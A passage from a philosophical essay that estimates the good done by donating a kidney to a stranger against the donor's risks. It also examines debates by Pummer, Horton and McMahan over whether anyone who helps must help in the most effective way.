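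2. A patient of the same age on dialysis lives about 5.1 years. Counting each year at 68 per cent gives 3.5 QALYs.
3. One transplant therefore adds about 8 QALYs.
4. A stranger's kidney leads to between 1.5 and 2 transplants that would not otherwise have happened. Multiplying 8 by 1.75 gives 14 QALYs.

The last step depends on chains. Many patients have a husband or sister who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't a match. A stranger's kidney can go to one of these patients, whose husband then gives his to a second patient, whose sister gives hers to a third. Kelly and Morrison wrote when chains averaged 4.6 transplants, but they did not credit the stranger with all of these, because a patient who is easy to match would probably have joined another chain within months.

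Kelly and Morrison thought anything from 7 to 20 QALYs was realistic. The common estimate at the time, 3.5 QALYs per transplant, would bring their total down to about 6. They argued for a higher figure mainly because the older estimate used patients from the 1990s, when transplants failed more often. But surgeons choose healthier patients for transplants, so some of the gap between 14 years and 5 would probably exist without the operation, and their estimate may be somewhat generous.

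Even 6 QALYs is a lot compared with modest forms of help. In a well-supplied country, a unit of donated blood adds about 0.006 QALY, so a donor who gives 144 times in her life adds less than one QALY in total.

### What the donor loses

Kelly and Morrison also counted the donor's losses in QALYs. They assumed the donor had sixty healthy years ahead, would spend two nights in hospital and would recover gradually over about five weeks.

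| Loss to the donor | How they worked it out | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Death from surgery | 3.1 in 10,000, times 60 years | 0.02 |
| Hospital and recovery | Less than two weeks of full health | under 0.04 |
| Later kidney failure | 1 in 100, times about 6 years | 0.06 |

The donor loses a little over 0.1 QALY in total, or about six weeks of healthy life, and the patients gain more than a hundred times as much.

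Surgery has since become safer. Allan Massie and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that about 3 American donors in 10,000 died within 90 days of the operation in the 1990s and 2000s, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 between 2013 and 2022. Richard Armitage, a medical researcher in Nottingham who has given a kidney to a stranger, uses older figures in *Alternate Choice Organ Counselling in Altruistic Non-Directed Solid Organ Donation* (2025). He puts the risk at roughly 1 in 3,000, and about three times higher for men than for women.

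Kidney failure is now the larger worry. In a 2014 study of 96,217 American donors, Muzaale and colleagues estimated that 90 donors in 10,000 would develop kidney failure in their lifetime, compared with 14 in 10,000 equally healthy people who kept both kidneys. That is an absolute increase of about three quarters of a percentage point. Opponents of donation prefer relative figures, and one put the increase in kidney disease at over 1,300 per cent. Donors who develop kidney failure get priority for a transplant.

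The psychiatrist Scott Alexander went through these studies before giving a kidney in October 2023, and described them in *My Left Kidney* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Muzaale's team found 34 cases of kidney failure per 10,000 over 15 years among donors who had given to a relative, and 15 per 10,000 among other donors. The difference could be chance, but it makes sense, since people whose relatives need a kidney may have inherited the same disease. Alexander thought his own added risk might be as low as half of one per cent.

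The most alarming evidence comes from Norway, where 1,901 donors had an extra 5 per cent chance of dying over 25 years compared with people who could have passed the donor screening. Most of the additional deaths were from autoimmune diseases that donation could hardly have caused, and the researchers again suspected inheritance, which is plausible but not certain. The American studies with well-matched controls followed donors for only six or seven years on average, and the ones that ran for decades compared donors with the general population, which is less healthy to begin with. The risks over the next fifty years for someone who gives a kidney at 25 are therefore still uncertain.

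Alexander's girlfriend at the time found a risk that the transplant doctors had not considered. Hospitals check a donor's kidneys with a CT scan. Using the standard rule for estimating radiation risk, she calculated that the scan could cause a fatal cancer in 1 donor in 660, more than ten times the current risk of dying from the surgery. Scientists dispute whether the rule holds at such low doses. Alexander asked for an MRI scan instead, which uses no radiation, and the hospital agreed.

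### A kidney or $1,400

If only the 14 QALYs mattered, a donor could do as much good by giving money to charity. At the time, GiveWell's top charities saved a life for about $3,000 to $5,000. If each life saved means 50 healthy years, that is $60 to $100 a QALY, so a kidney does about as much good as a gift of $1,400. GiveWell's more recent costs hardly change this estimate. Alexander puts the equivalent gift at $5,000 to $10,000, which seems too high, since at GiveWell's costs that would save one or two whole lives.

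Readers of Kelly and Morrison's essay used this to argue against donating. One would not give up a kidney for $2,000, even to pass the money on to charity. For that person, giving an extra $2,000 does at least as much good as the operation and hurts less, so there is no reason to donate the kidney. Another calculated that someone who would otherwise donate two weeks' earnings does net harm by spending those weeks recovering from surgery.

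The earnings argument is correct when the donor loses pay. If Ruth took two weeks of unpaid leave, she would lose about £1,125, which would buy between 13 and 18 QALYs through bed nets, about as many as her kidney would produce. If she needed four weeks of unpaid leave, the lost wages could do about twice as much good as the kidney. But if her employer or the health service covers her pay, she loses no wages and the argument doesn't apply. One donor in the discussion used paid holiday, spent the time reading books and was working again after five days.

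Without the lost pay, the argument depends on the pain, fear and risk. Kelly and Morrison replied that donating a kidney adds to gifts of money rather than replacing them. They would not encourage anyone to donate who would then give less to good charities, but they saw no reason why this should happen. They thought the comparison made people's failure to give as much money as they could an excuse for refusing to do something else worthwhile. Another commenter added that people who made the comparison did not seem to give the extra $2,000. Unless they do, the patients lose 14 QALYs and no one is helped instead.

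A supporter of the essay offered two test cases. In the first, someone who gives a tenth of her income is choosing between a teaching job at $50,000 and a less useful job at $55,000. If every helpful choice had to match the best charity, she would have to ask whether teaching did more good than a $5,000 donation, although she would have donated only $500 of the extra pay. In the second, an older woman is drowning and you are wearing expensive clothes. Saving her might add ten years of life, which bed nets could provide for about $1,000. If you refuse any help that does less good than the same sacrifice made through a charity, you may have to let her drown to save your clothes.

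Almost nobody will accept that. The case refutes a policy of skipping every good act that falls below the standard set by the best charities. It doesn't show that anyone must give a kidney, as the commenter said, because ruining a suit is not like having surgery, and the woman is in front of you. The policy also wrongly assumes that what you save by not helping will go to a better cause, when in fact you will go on wearing the suit if you let her drown, and no child will get a bed net.

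### Do all sacrifices come out of one budget?

Some readers defended the comparison by saying they really were at the limit of what they could sacrifice. One had been giving away more than half of his income, and another had used savings to change to a more useful career. On this view, people can bear only so much sacrifice, whether in time, money, pain or risk, so someone who donates a kidney will give less in other ways. They should therefore choose the sacrifices that do the most good.

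Whether that is true depends on the donor's character. Losing pay reduces what she can give, but a month of discomfort could make her more or less generous. Singer thought that people become more generous with practice. A donor might also give less because she feels she has done her part, and Pummer's view that sacrifices add up over a life could give her some support for this. But by Kelly and Morrison's figures, the operation adds only about six weeks of healthy life to her total sacrifice, so it could excuse her from very little.

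Even someone with a single budget would sometimes give a kidney. Suppose he starts with the sacrifices that do the most good for the least pain. Giving his first or second $2,000 hurts much less than surgery, but each gift hurts more than the last, and eventually giving another $2,000 would be worse for him than losing a kidney. At that point he should donate the kidney. The budget argument therefore implies that generous people should give money before they give a kidney. It doesn't excuse someone who stops giving money well short of that point and also keeps his kidney.

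Alexander had a different reason for keeping the two apart. He agreed that donating a kidney is only moderately effective compared with funding malaria nets, but said he wanted, just once, to do something good that would make people like him more instead of less. Spending money on his self-image would take it away from people at risk of malaria, whereas a spare kidney has no other use, so he could give it for the warm feeling without taking anything from them. This applies Yudkowsky's advice to buy fuzzies separately to a kidney instead of cash. The advice suits kidney donation better than an hour at the soup kitchen, because the volunteer might have earned money in that hour.

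He also hoped that donors would get people to consider reforms to the transplant system. Kelly and Morrison thought that ending the American kidney shortage would save about 160,000 QALYs a year, so even a small influence on policy would do more good than donating a kidney. Donors' influence on policy is harder to test than anything else in their estimate.

### Would fewer donors mean better treatments?

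A more surprising objection is that donors harm future patients. According to this argument, each kidney a stranger donates shrinks the future market for artificial ones, so companies have less to gain from growing or building artificial kidneys, which would solve the shortage permanently.

The obvious reply is that the same reasoning condemns bed nets, since they make a malaria vaccine less profitable, and even implies that we should welcome more kidney disease, because a larger market would attract more investors. A company that could make a working kidney would also have plenty of customers despite donations to strangers. Only 447 Americans gave a kidney to a stranger in 2023, according to *One minute ask help pass the End Kidney Deaths Act*, an appeal by one such donor, while about 9,000 people died on the waiting list.

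The prospect of better treatments is a reason to give a kidney soon. Kelly and Morrison point out that a transplant today may keep a patient alive until those treatments arrive. The same treatments would also help a donor whose remaining kidney fails in thirty years.

### After the kidney, the liver

The demand on living donors may not end with one kidney, because they can also give part of the liver, which grows back. Armitage argues that British hospitals should tell anyone who offers either organ about both. Between April 2023 and March 2024, 907 living people in Britain gave a kidney, 48 of them to a stranger through the general scheme, and 31 gave part of a liver. Liver donors are more likely to die in surgery (about 2 in 1,000 overall), though the smallest operation is less risky. Kidney donors face a greater long-term risk, especially if they are young. A young volunteer might therefore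 do better to give part of her liver, but she can't choose that if nobody tells her about it.

Telling donors that they can give both a kidney and part of their liver may lead some of them to give both. Armitage (2025), in *Serial Living Solid Organ Donation*, reports that 220 Americans gave a second organ between 1994 and 2023, most of them part of a liver after a kidney. He worries that after the first donation, others will see them as people who will agree to donate again. A sick relative may press them, and other people may hint that a truly good person would do it again. Some may volunteer because they fear rejection, which psychologists call pathological altruism. Armitage knows of no data on how often donors face such pressure or volunteer out of such fear.

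His concern applies Cullity's problem to the body. If we judge each request as if it were the first, a person who has just recovered from giving a kidney owes the next patient a piece of her liver. Almost everyone would say she has done enough. Defenders of lifetime totals can only partly explain this, because the six weeks of healthy life she lost by donating are less than a regular charity donor gives up over a few years. It seems to matter more that the second request is also for a part of her body.

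### Lowering the cost to donors

In February 2026 German Lopez, a New York Times columnist who had given a kidney to a 23-year-old stranger, urged his readers to do the same. In an article excerpted in *Kidney donation, in today's NYT*, Lopez (2026) wrote that nearly 50,000 Americans die each year because there are not enough kidneys. Alexander gives a range of 5,000 to 40,000, and the waiting-list figure is about 9,000. The higher numbers presumably include people who never got onto the list. Lopez also describes a chain that led to 126 transplants, but that number is weak evidence of what one more donor achieves. Newser's *The Case for Why You Should Donate a Kidney* (2026) quotes him as saying that helping people directly is one of the few ways to improve the world immediately.

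The newspaper printed replies under the heading *The Many Gifts of Kidney Donation*. A 17-year-old put kidney donation in the same class as carrying his grandparents' groceries and shovelling a neighbour's pavement. Two other letters came from Samir Parikh, a kidney specialist and president of the American Society of Nephrology, and from Brackett, who gave a kidney to her daughter-in-law in 2008 and is still well (Parikh and Brackett, 2026). Parikh welcomed the Honor Our Living Donors Act, which he says passed on 3 February 2026. The Act repays donors' travel costs and lost wages if their own income is low enough. Under the earlier rules that Kelly and Morrison describe, the recipient's income also counted, so a poor donor could be refused repayment because the recipient was better off.

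According to EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026), the Living Donor Protection Act would stop life, disability and long-term-care insurers from turning people away or charging them more merely for being donors, and would bring recovery from donation under medical leave law. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons (2026) announced on 2 December that the Senate had passed the bill. The PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with an inherited kidney disease, adds that the vote was by unanimous consent, and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) also welcomed it. EconoTimes found no such vote in the official record on 3 December, but the record may have been out of date. The House of Representatives still has to pass the bill.

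A third proposal would pay donors. Alexander supported a campaign for a $100,000 tax credit, and the bill now before Congress offers half that. Donors would receive $10,000 a year for five years, according to the Office of Congresswoman Nicole Malliotakis' *Malliotakis Reintroduces Bipartisan End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025). The text on the U.S. Congress' page for the *End Kidney Deaths Act* limits the credit to non-directed donors, who give a kidney to a stranger. Congress Docket's *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) lists no action since the bill went to committee in April 2025.

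Titmuss would have hated this bill, but his evidence about blood is a poor guide here. Paying for blood threatened a large supply of donated blood, whereas only a few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger. If payment put off every one of them, about 450 paid donors would make up the loss. His concern about poverty is more serious, since $50,000 would tempt a poor person far more than a rich one. Paying over five years through the tax system may discourage people who are desperate for cash, but it doesn't remove the inequality.

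The credit would also reverse the argument about $1,400. A donor could give the $50,000 to a malaria charity and save about nine lives, in addition to the good done by the kidney itself. A reader who would not give up a kidney for $2,000 might well do it for $50,000, and a maximiser would have to think hard before refusing.

### Has anyone shown that there is a duty?

Singer's strong principle implies a duty to give a kidney to a stranger, but people who reject the principle often do so because of that implication, so appealing to it can't settle for them whether the duty exists. Sobel's case of Joe and Sally doesn't settle the question either.

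Under Scheffler's formula, a donor who loses 0.1 QALY and may count her own losses thirty times over must donate, because her weighted loss is 3, far below the 14 that others would gain. To refuse, she would have to count her own losses about 140 times over. But if donation really did cause the Norwegian deaths, and each took away ten healthy years, her loss rises by 0.5 to 0.6 QALY. Her weighted loss is then 18, and she may refuse. So even with a fairly generous permission to favour herself, whether she may refuse can depend on a medical question that nobody has fully answered.

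The 0.1 also leaves out fear. Kelly and Morrison say that fear, rather than the weeks of recovery, stops most people from donating. Fear is a loss to the person who feels it, and for some people it would easily outweigh everything else in the table. A moral theory that lets people give extra weight to their own losses has to let them count fear, at least if they are still afraid after looking at the actual risks.

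The arguments for a duty to give blood are weaker for kidneys. Donating a kidney requires surgery under general anaesthetic, so it is hard to call it an easy rescue. Snelling's argument from free riding also has less force, since most people will never need a kidney, and those who would accept one from a dead donor can do their part without any sacrifice by registering to donate their own after death.

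A fair share of the burden would also be very small if everyone took part. Kelly and Morrison report that about 20,000 more Americans join the waiting list each year than get a transplant. If half of American adults were healthy enough and willing, each would have roughly a 1 in 130 chance of having to give a kidney over fifty years. Multiplied by the donor's loss, that chance comes to an expected loss of about seven hours of healthy life. It would be reasonable to ask everyone to accept those odds. But no such arrangement exists, so a person who volunteers now will almost certainly have the operation if she passes the tests. On Murphy's view, she need not bear more than her share just because others don't take part.

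So nobody has shown that people must give a kidney, except from premises that already demand a great deal. The estimates do show that the sacrifice is smaller than Arthur supposed, and that people who find the idea absurd may be reacting to something other than its size. Many people would think it outrageous to tell Ruth that she ought to give up a kidney, but only a little rude to tell her that she ought to give more money. Hospitals act on that reaction by checking that donors aren't being pressured. Alexander's hospital asked him about this repeatedly, and in Britain an independent assessor must interview every living donor to rule it out, though nobody does the same for people who give money to charity.

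Yet the demand to give money is far larger. A tenth of Ruth's income over forty years is £120,000, which would buy at least 1,400 QALYs through nets, a hundred times as many as her kidney would provide.

If a person has a special claim to her own body, that may be a good reason for her to keep a kidney that a stranger badly needs, but it is not a reason to keep $1,400. Anyone who refuses the operation because it is too intimate or too frightening can do about as much good by donating that amount, and the objection that began with Arthur's kidney example does not excuse a well-off person from doing so.

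## If you help, must you help the most? 2016 to 2026

Most people who think Joe may keep his kidney would add that, if he does decide to help somebody, he may choose whom to help and how. But Scheffler's formula would let Ruth read the newspaper instead of earning the wage, and would not let her give blood instead. Since 2016 several philosophers have defended much the same verdict without relying on the formula. Their conditional duty, to help the most if you help at all, threatens modest local acts more directly than any demand to give until it hurts, because Ruth can't avoid it just by pointing out how much she has already given.

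### One arm or two

The case for the duty rests mainly on three imaginary rescues. In one, which Derek Parfit published in 1982, you can do nothing, save a stranger's right arm by making a great sacrifice, or save both his arms by making the same sacrifice. Parfit thought that you may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to save only one arm.

In Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a man enters a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird. He needs a hand free to clear his way out, so he can carry only one, and he takes the bird. Perhaps he had no duty to risk his life by going in, but once inside he should plainly have taken the child.

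The philosopher Joe Horton added another case in 2017. In it, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can let the building crush your arms and save either one child or both.

In each case the helper may refuse because helping would require such a large sacrifice. But that doesn't justify helping less, since you would lose your arms whether you saved one child or two. Pummer explains this using permitting reasons in *The Rules of Rescue*. The loss of your arms is a strong permitting reason to do nothing, but you have no comparable reason to save only one child.

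Kagan's case is the weakest of the three. A commenter on a blog post by Pummer pointed out that the rescuer doesn't know about the child until he goes in, which may be why he was free to stay outside. Horton's case avoids this problem because you know about both children from the start.

### The All or Nothing Problem

Horton saw that these verdicts lead to an unpleasant conclusion:

1. It is permissible to save neither child.
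2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. So if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither.

A person who follows line 3 lets a child die whom he was ready to save. He keeps his arms and avoids doing wrong, but gains nothing else. The step to line 3 still looks harmless, because someone who must choose between a permissible act and a wrong one surely ought to choose the permissible one.

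The conclusion looks even worse in an example from McMahan's *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018). A white person and a black person will die unless a racist saves them, and the rescue will hurt him badly whether he saves one or both. He would accept the injury to save the white person, but he refuses to save the black person. If saving only one is wrong, line 3 implies that he ought to let both die. McMahan finds it inconceivable that the white person should have to die because her rescuer is a racist.

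Horton solves the problem by revising line 1. He thinks people must be able to justify what they do to those it affects. Someone who won't give up his arms for anybody can tell both children that the sacrifice is too great, but someone prepared to give them up for one child can't say that to the other. So you may do nothing if you are unwilling to make the sacrifice, but if you are willing to make it for one child, you ought to save both. If you won't save both, saving one is still better than saving none. Horton allows an exception for people with an adequate personal reason to prefer the less good result.

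On Horton's solution, the more willing people are to help, the more they have to do. Pummer objects that a person who is willing to do something heroic may still be free not to do it. Giving up one's arms to save both children goes beyond duty, but Horton's solution makes it an obligation for anyone willing to do it. Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, adds that willingness is too unsettled to determine what a person must do. Someone can be willing to make the rescue and also willing to keep his arms and let the children die, and may not know which he will do until he does it.

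In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer accepted lines 1 and 2 but denied that line 3 follows. On his view, saving one child is wrong when you could save both, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one. Philosophers had long discussed a similar case, which Daniel Muñoz and Pummer mention in an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of The All or Nothing Problem*. A man ought not to commit murder, but if he is going to, he ought to do it gently, though a gentle murder is still wrong.

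Pummer also holds that a wrong act can deserve praise. A woman who lets the building crush her arms to save one child deserves praise because very few people would do that, but we can also blame her for leaving another child to die for no reason. The neighbour who stayed on the pavement did nothing wrong but deserves no praise. These judgments seem paradoxical only if we expect a single verdict to cover everything about what a person did.

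Wang thinks Pummer's permission covers too few cases. Suppose you can give up your fingers to relieve a hundred children of severe pain in theirs, and the same sacrifice could also save another child's life. It would be wrong to relieve only the pain. But Wang doubts that the children's pain outweighs the loss of your fingers. If it doesn't, relieving it is no better than doing nothing, so Pummer's permission to do the next best thing doesn't apply. Wang still thinks you may do it. Pummer could reply that people may always give their own losses less weight than an impartial observer would.

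McMahan argues that if you can pull the children out one after the other, saving the first can't be wrong, because you have to do it to save both, but it is wrong to stop there. If a single act determines how many you save, he suggests that saving one may be wrong but not impermissible, because although you ought to save both, saving one is better than saving nobody, which is permissible. He isn't confident that this idea is coherent. Wang defends a similar category of acts that are wrong yet permissible.

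Others keep the link between lines 2 and 3, or drop line 2. Chris Tucker argues that permissible acts are always morally better than wrong ones. On this view, saving one child is better than doing nothing if those are your only options, but worse if you could also have saved both. That is consistent, but we could hardly expect the child who would have lived to accept it. Hui Jin denies that saving only one is wrong. Pummer's answer seems the best of these because it matches the advice a sensible bystander would give, which is to save both children or, failing that, one.

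### From rescues to charities

Pummer argued in a blog post in December 2014, and more fully in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), that giving to charity is the same sort of choice as a rescue in which the rescuer loses their arms. If it were not, the dispute would matter little to donors. According to a commonly cited comparison, $40,000 can train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States, or pay for operations on two thousand people in Africa with trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. The comparison overstates the benefit of the operations, which mostly stop people's sight getting worse and do not restore it, but a gap a tenth as large would be enough for Pummer's argument.

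Pummer opposed what he called the Common Assumption, that if it's up to you whether to help, it's also up to you which helpful act to perform. He had put the idea to at least three hundred people and estimated that about half found it plausible. His counterexample is a case called Arm Donor. A runaway train is heading for one person on track A, and another is heading for a hundred people on track B. You can stop either train by putting your arm on the track, but the tracks are too far apart for you to stop both. Pummer thinks that you may keep your arm, but that if you give it up, it would be wrong to save the one person and leave the hundred to die.

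He supports this with a principle he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. In its weakest form, the principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than another act open to you if the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and everything else is equal. Sacrifice here includes damage to your projects and relationships as well as to your health or finances.

Arthur would have said that the money belongs to the donor. Pummer replies that ownership doesn't settle even whether you may refuse to give. If you owned $1,000 and giving it away would leave you no worse off overall, perhaps because you enjoy helping, it would be wrong to keep it when it could save a life. So he doesn't think owning the money can entitle you to save one person with it when you could save a hundred. He says the same about the idea that people are simply free to choose, whether or not helping requires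 a sacrifice.

Another worry is that, in practice, people who come to believe that a gift to the guide dogs is wrong might stop giving, since that is the easiest way to avoid doing wrong. Pummer observes that a view can be true even if believing it has bad effects, and that a few donors who moved to the best charities could make up for many who stopped giving. He also suggests that whether you are permitted to keep your money may depend on why you keep it. You may keep it because you would miss it, but perhaps not merely to avoid doing wrong by giving it badly.

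### McMahan's reply

McMahan supports effective altruism and admits that his argument will disappoint others who support it. He tests the conditional duty on the case of Leona Helmsley, an American billionaire who left between $3 billion and $8 billion. Most of it went to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. She had also listed medical care for poor people, especially children, but later removed it.

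If she was free to keep the money, McMahan thinks her gift differs from the rescues because she had not yet paid anything when she chose the dogs. He illustrates this by changing Kagan's case so that the child is near one entrance of the building, the bird is near another, and the rescuer has time to go in only once. In Kagan's version, the rescuer has already run the risk when he chooses, so saving the child requires no further sacrifice and becomes his duty. It would be his duty even if a crowd had thrown him in against his will. In McMahan's version, the risk still lies ahead whichever entrance he picks, so it still excuses him from saving the child. Donors are in this position, because they choose a charity before they pay.

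When Parfit's rescuer saves one arm instead of two, the stranger loses an arm and nobody gains. But if Helmsley had given the money to sick children instead of dogs, fewer dogs would have found homes. Her failure to help the children was not gratuitous, because the money helped the dogs, even if it did less good.

Finally, she cared about dogs, so giving elsewhere would have been a loss to her on top of the money. The same is true of donors who support research into a rare disease because it killed someone they loved.

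McMahan does not think this clears Helmsley altogether. He believes nobody could be morally entitled to keep so much, and that she ought to have done the most good she could with the part she wasn't entitled to. He defends only her freedom to decide how to use the rest.

Arm Donor weakens the points about timing and about the people who lose out. You choose a track and lose your arm in a single act, so you haven't already made the sacrifice when you choose. The person on track A also dies if you save the hundred, so your failure to save that person isn't gratuitous in McMahan's sense. If it is still wrong to save the one, neither point can excuse a donor. Pummer's 2014 post contains a milder case with the same structure. One person is drowning in a lake fifty miles to your west, a hundred are drowning in a lake fifty miles to your east, and reaching either lake would cost you $200. It seems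 that you ought to go east if you go at all, even if you may stay where you are.

McMahan partly agrees. He finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer may save the bird when he could just as safely save the child. In a late addition to his essay, he notes that his reasoning seems to have other unwelcome results. Two ways of rescuing someone might be equally effective and equally hard on the rescuer, but one might injure the person rescued. If the rescue is beyond duty and only the burden on the rescuer matters, McMahan's argument seems to allow the rescuer to choose the harmful way. He suggests that the less good act may be wrong, though not impermissible and perhaps not blameworthy.

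### How much an attachment can excuse

The best defence of giving to a less effective charity is that you care about its cause, and Pummer accepts this in part. He thinks you may give $1,000 to fight blindness, a cause close to your heart, even if another charity would do slightly more good with the money. Kagan had conceded something similar in 1989. He thought ordinary morality lets people pursue their own interests at the expense of the greater good, but doesn't let them act in ways that serve neither.

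Pummer denies that a small attachment can excuse a large loss. He changes Arm Donor so that saving the hundred would mean losing your arm and also getting a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one. So he proposes stronger versions of his principle, under which you must choose the much better act even if it requires a slightly, moderately or much greater sacrifice. He finds the first of these convincing and thinks the principle becomes less plausible as it gets stronger. In the 2014 post he imagines a lifeguard who has worked at the western lake for years and is devoted to helping people there. Pummer doesn't think the lifeguard may save one person there and leave a hundred strangers to drown in the other lake.

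Pummer makes a possible exception for people who are very badly off and for those who have already given up a great deal to help others. They may not be required to suffer even a sore throat to help someone. If so, a woman who has given a tenth of her income to malaria charities for thirty years may give her next £50 to a favourite charity instead, but a man who has never given anything may not. Pummer also notes that donors, unlike Arm Donors, can split what they give, so an attachment to a charity may justify sending it some of the money but not all of it.

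In 2024, Christian Barry and Seth Lazar examined a principle they call Symmetry, along with two rivals. It would set a measurable limit on how much an attachment can excuse. Under Symmetry, if you would have a duty to make a certain sacrifice for a certain benefit when nothing else was at stake, you must also make it when you have already chosen to go beyond duty. So if you would have to give up £15 to spare a child an illness, then once you have chosen to go beyond duty, you must also give up an attachment that matters to you about as much as £15 to provide that benefit.

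Thomas Sinclair objects to an earlier step in the argument. According to Wang, he accepts the conditional duty where people have moral claims on us, but not where we would merely be giving someone a benefit they have no claim to. The argument from rescue cases assumes that we should do the most good by default and that any departure needs an excuse. That assumption fits a collapsing building, where each child has a claim to be rescued and you owe both of them an explanation. Where nobody has a claim, there is no such default, so a donor who buys instruments for a school band needs no excuse for passing over a better-run band in the next county.

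This limits the duty less than it might seem to, because the charities that effective altruists recommend mostly prevent deaths. If a child drowning in a pond has a claim on passers-by, a child who will die of malaria without a bed net seems to have one on people who could easily pay for the net. Sinclair's distinction is much more convincing when both gifts would provide amenities.

The conditional duty seems to let effective altruists criticise ineffective giving without saying how much anyone must give. Brian Berkey argued in 2020 that this middle position is unstable, and it does have problems on both sides. To condemn a gift to the hospice that nursed your mother, you must hold that your attachment is real but too small to justify the loss of so much good. But the pleasure of a restaurant meal is smaller still, so the same reasoning would condemn the meal. If you make M large enough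 to protect the meal, you will usually protect the hospice gift too. The duty then applies only to donors who don't much mind where their money goes.

McMahan reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that effective altruists might do better to argue openly that morality demands more than people suppose. The problem affects Pummer less than his 2016 article suggests, because he assumed only for the sake of argument that people have no duty to give more. In the blog post, he said he suspected that few of us, himself included, give enough.

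### The rules of rescue applied to giving

In his 2023 book, Pummer tries to show that the rules for nearby rescues also govern ordinary giving. He compares rescuing someone from a pond at a cost of $6,000 with saving someone by giving $3,000 to a malaria charity. If you have only $6,000, and no permission applies, you must walk past the pond and save two people through the charity. He considers whether it matters that the person in the pond is closer and more conspicuous, that you may be the only one who can help, or that injustice caused the distant need. He concludes that none of these makes it wrong to ignore the pond but permissible to ignore the charity.

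Whether someone who helps must help the most can depend on how much they have sacrificed over their lifetime. It can also depend on a special connection, which can strengthen the permission to help a particular person. If your nephew is in the pond, for example, you may save him. Pummer also briefly allows an exception where a donation has only a very small chance of saving the greater number.

In a 2024 review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Violetta Igneski disagrees with Pummer about the pond and doubts that many readers will agree either. This disagreement matters because Pummer builds the theory from judgments about cases. Igneski also asks what justifies the permissions based on autonomy and how strong they are. Without answers, it is hard to predict when these permissions will outweigh a stranger's need, and Pummer simply assumes that the two will balance somewhere moderate.

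Igneski also objects that giving to an aid agency may not save people in the way that pulling them from a pond does. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Larry Temkin argue that foreign aid can weaken local democratic institutions, and Temkin thinks it may do more harm than good. This is a fair warning about some aid, but the political damage would have to be large to cancel the benefit of bed nets. Pummer's principle would apply whichever charity is best, and equally to a donor choosing between two local hospices, one much better run than the other.

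In her 2023 Cambridge dissertation, Emma Curran rejects both Horton's and Pummer's arguments from rescue cases for the conditional duty, and defends reasons to do less than the best.

### A sponsored run for the hospice

Suppose Daniel is going to run a half-marathon, and his friends will give £500 to any charity he chooses. The run will be just as hard whichever he picks, so the case is quite like Horton's. Spent on bed nets, £500 buys six to eight years of healthy life. QALYs are a poor measure of what a hospice does for people in their last weeks, but it is hard to believe that £500 does as much good at a hospice.

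If Daniel chose the hospice because its leaflet was on top of the pile, he acted wrongly according to both Pummer's principle and Horton's. McMahan's original argument would imply that he did nothing wrong, because he hadn't yet run when he chose, and the hospice's patients would have lost out if he had chosen nets.

More often, a runner like Daniel chooses the hospice because it nursed his mother. Horton's exception for an adequate personal reason seems to fit him well, since gratitude is a much better reason than a passion for birds. Pummer's special connections help him less, because Daniel's connection is with his mother and perhaps the nurses, not with the patients who will benefit from the money. Pummer would have to count going against Daniel's gratitude as a sacrifice, and weigh it against the good that nets would do. Pummer might well tell Daniel to put both charities on the form.

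Sponsors also affect the comparison. Friends who knew Daniel's mother may give £500 to the hospice but only £50 to a malaria charity they have never heard of. If the malaria charity does ten times as much good per pound, Daniel does about as much good by running for the hospice, and the conditional duty doesn't apply.

Daniel may be willing to run only for the hospice, even if nets are clearly better. Pummer's conditional permission then allows him to do so, and his friends can admire him for it without guilt. Horton would also rather he ran for the hospice than stayed at home. The principle that produced line 3 would lead him to stay at home, the kind of result that Horton, Pummer and McMahan all set out to avoid.

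### A shift at the soup kitchen

Ruth's hour at the soup kitchen raises the same problem as an hour giving blood, because she could work for pay instead and send the wage to the malaria charity. If she would find the paid shift no worse than volunteering, the weakest version of Pummer's principle implies that volunteering is wrong. If she would find the paid shift slightly more tedious, the next version probably implies the same.

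Pummer doesn't say whether "much worse" refers to the ratio between two outcomes or the amount of good lost. In Arm Donor, the bad choice leaves ninety-nine more people dead. When Ruth spends an hour at the kitchen, children lose about two months of healthy life between them. The ratio between her options may be larger than the ratio between some charities, but two months is a much smaller loss than ninety-nine lives. If Pummer means the amount, a single shift may be too small for the principle to cover, and it would apply only to what Ruth does with her Saturdays over many years.

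McMahan expected his argument to relieve people who volunteer at animal shelters instead of raising money for nets, and the same remark applies to people who volunteer at the kitchen. But his point about people losing out applies only to volunteers who make a difference. If the kitchen already has all the volunteers it can use, nobody there would lose anything if Ruth raised money instead of working her shift. She could still justify the shift by how much she enjoys the company.

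The regular who opens the kitchen every Saturday is in a stronger position because people rely on her to turn up, and she may have promised to. Pummer's principle applies only when everything else is equal, so it doesn't apply if she has made a promise.

### A unit of blood

Helmsley's dogs received money that could have gone to sick children, but Ruth could not have given her blood to a malaria charity instead. If she hadn't donated it, it would have stayed in her body. She could have spent the hour on something else, but a salaried teacher who gives blood on a free morning, with no extra shift to take, uses up nothing that another charity could have had.

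Whether this clears the teacher depends on how broadly we interpret "no costlier". In Arm Donor and the guide-dog example, the helper gives up the same thing either way. But Pummer's principle, as he states it, compares any two acts that require equal sacrifice, even if the helper gives up different things. Suppose giving blood is about as much trouble to the teacher as parting with £15. In a well-supplied country, donating the £15 would do about thirty times as much good as giving blood. If she gives blood and keeps her money, the principle implies that she has done wrong, because she could have done much more good with no greater sacrifice. Visiting a lonely neighbour would be wrong for the same reason. A principle with these results seems mistaken.

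Pummer's defenders could limit the duty to whatever the helper has already decided to give. The duty would still apply to Helmsley's will and Daniel's sponsor form, but not to the teacher, because no other charity could have made better use of her blood. One drawback is that a donor with an unwanted piano and £500 to spare could avoid the duty by giving away the piano, because no malaria charity wants one. This may be acceptable, though, if she was free to give nothing.

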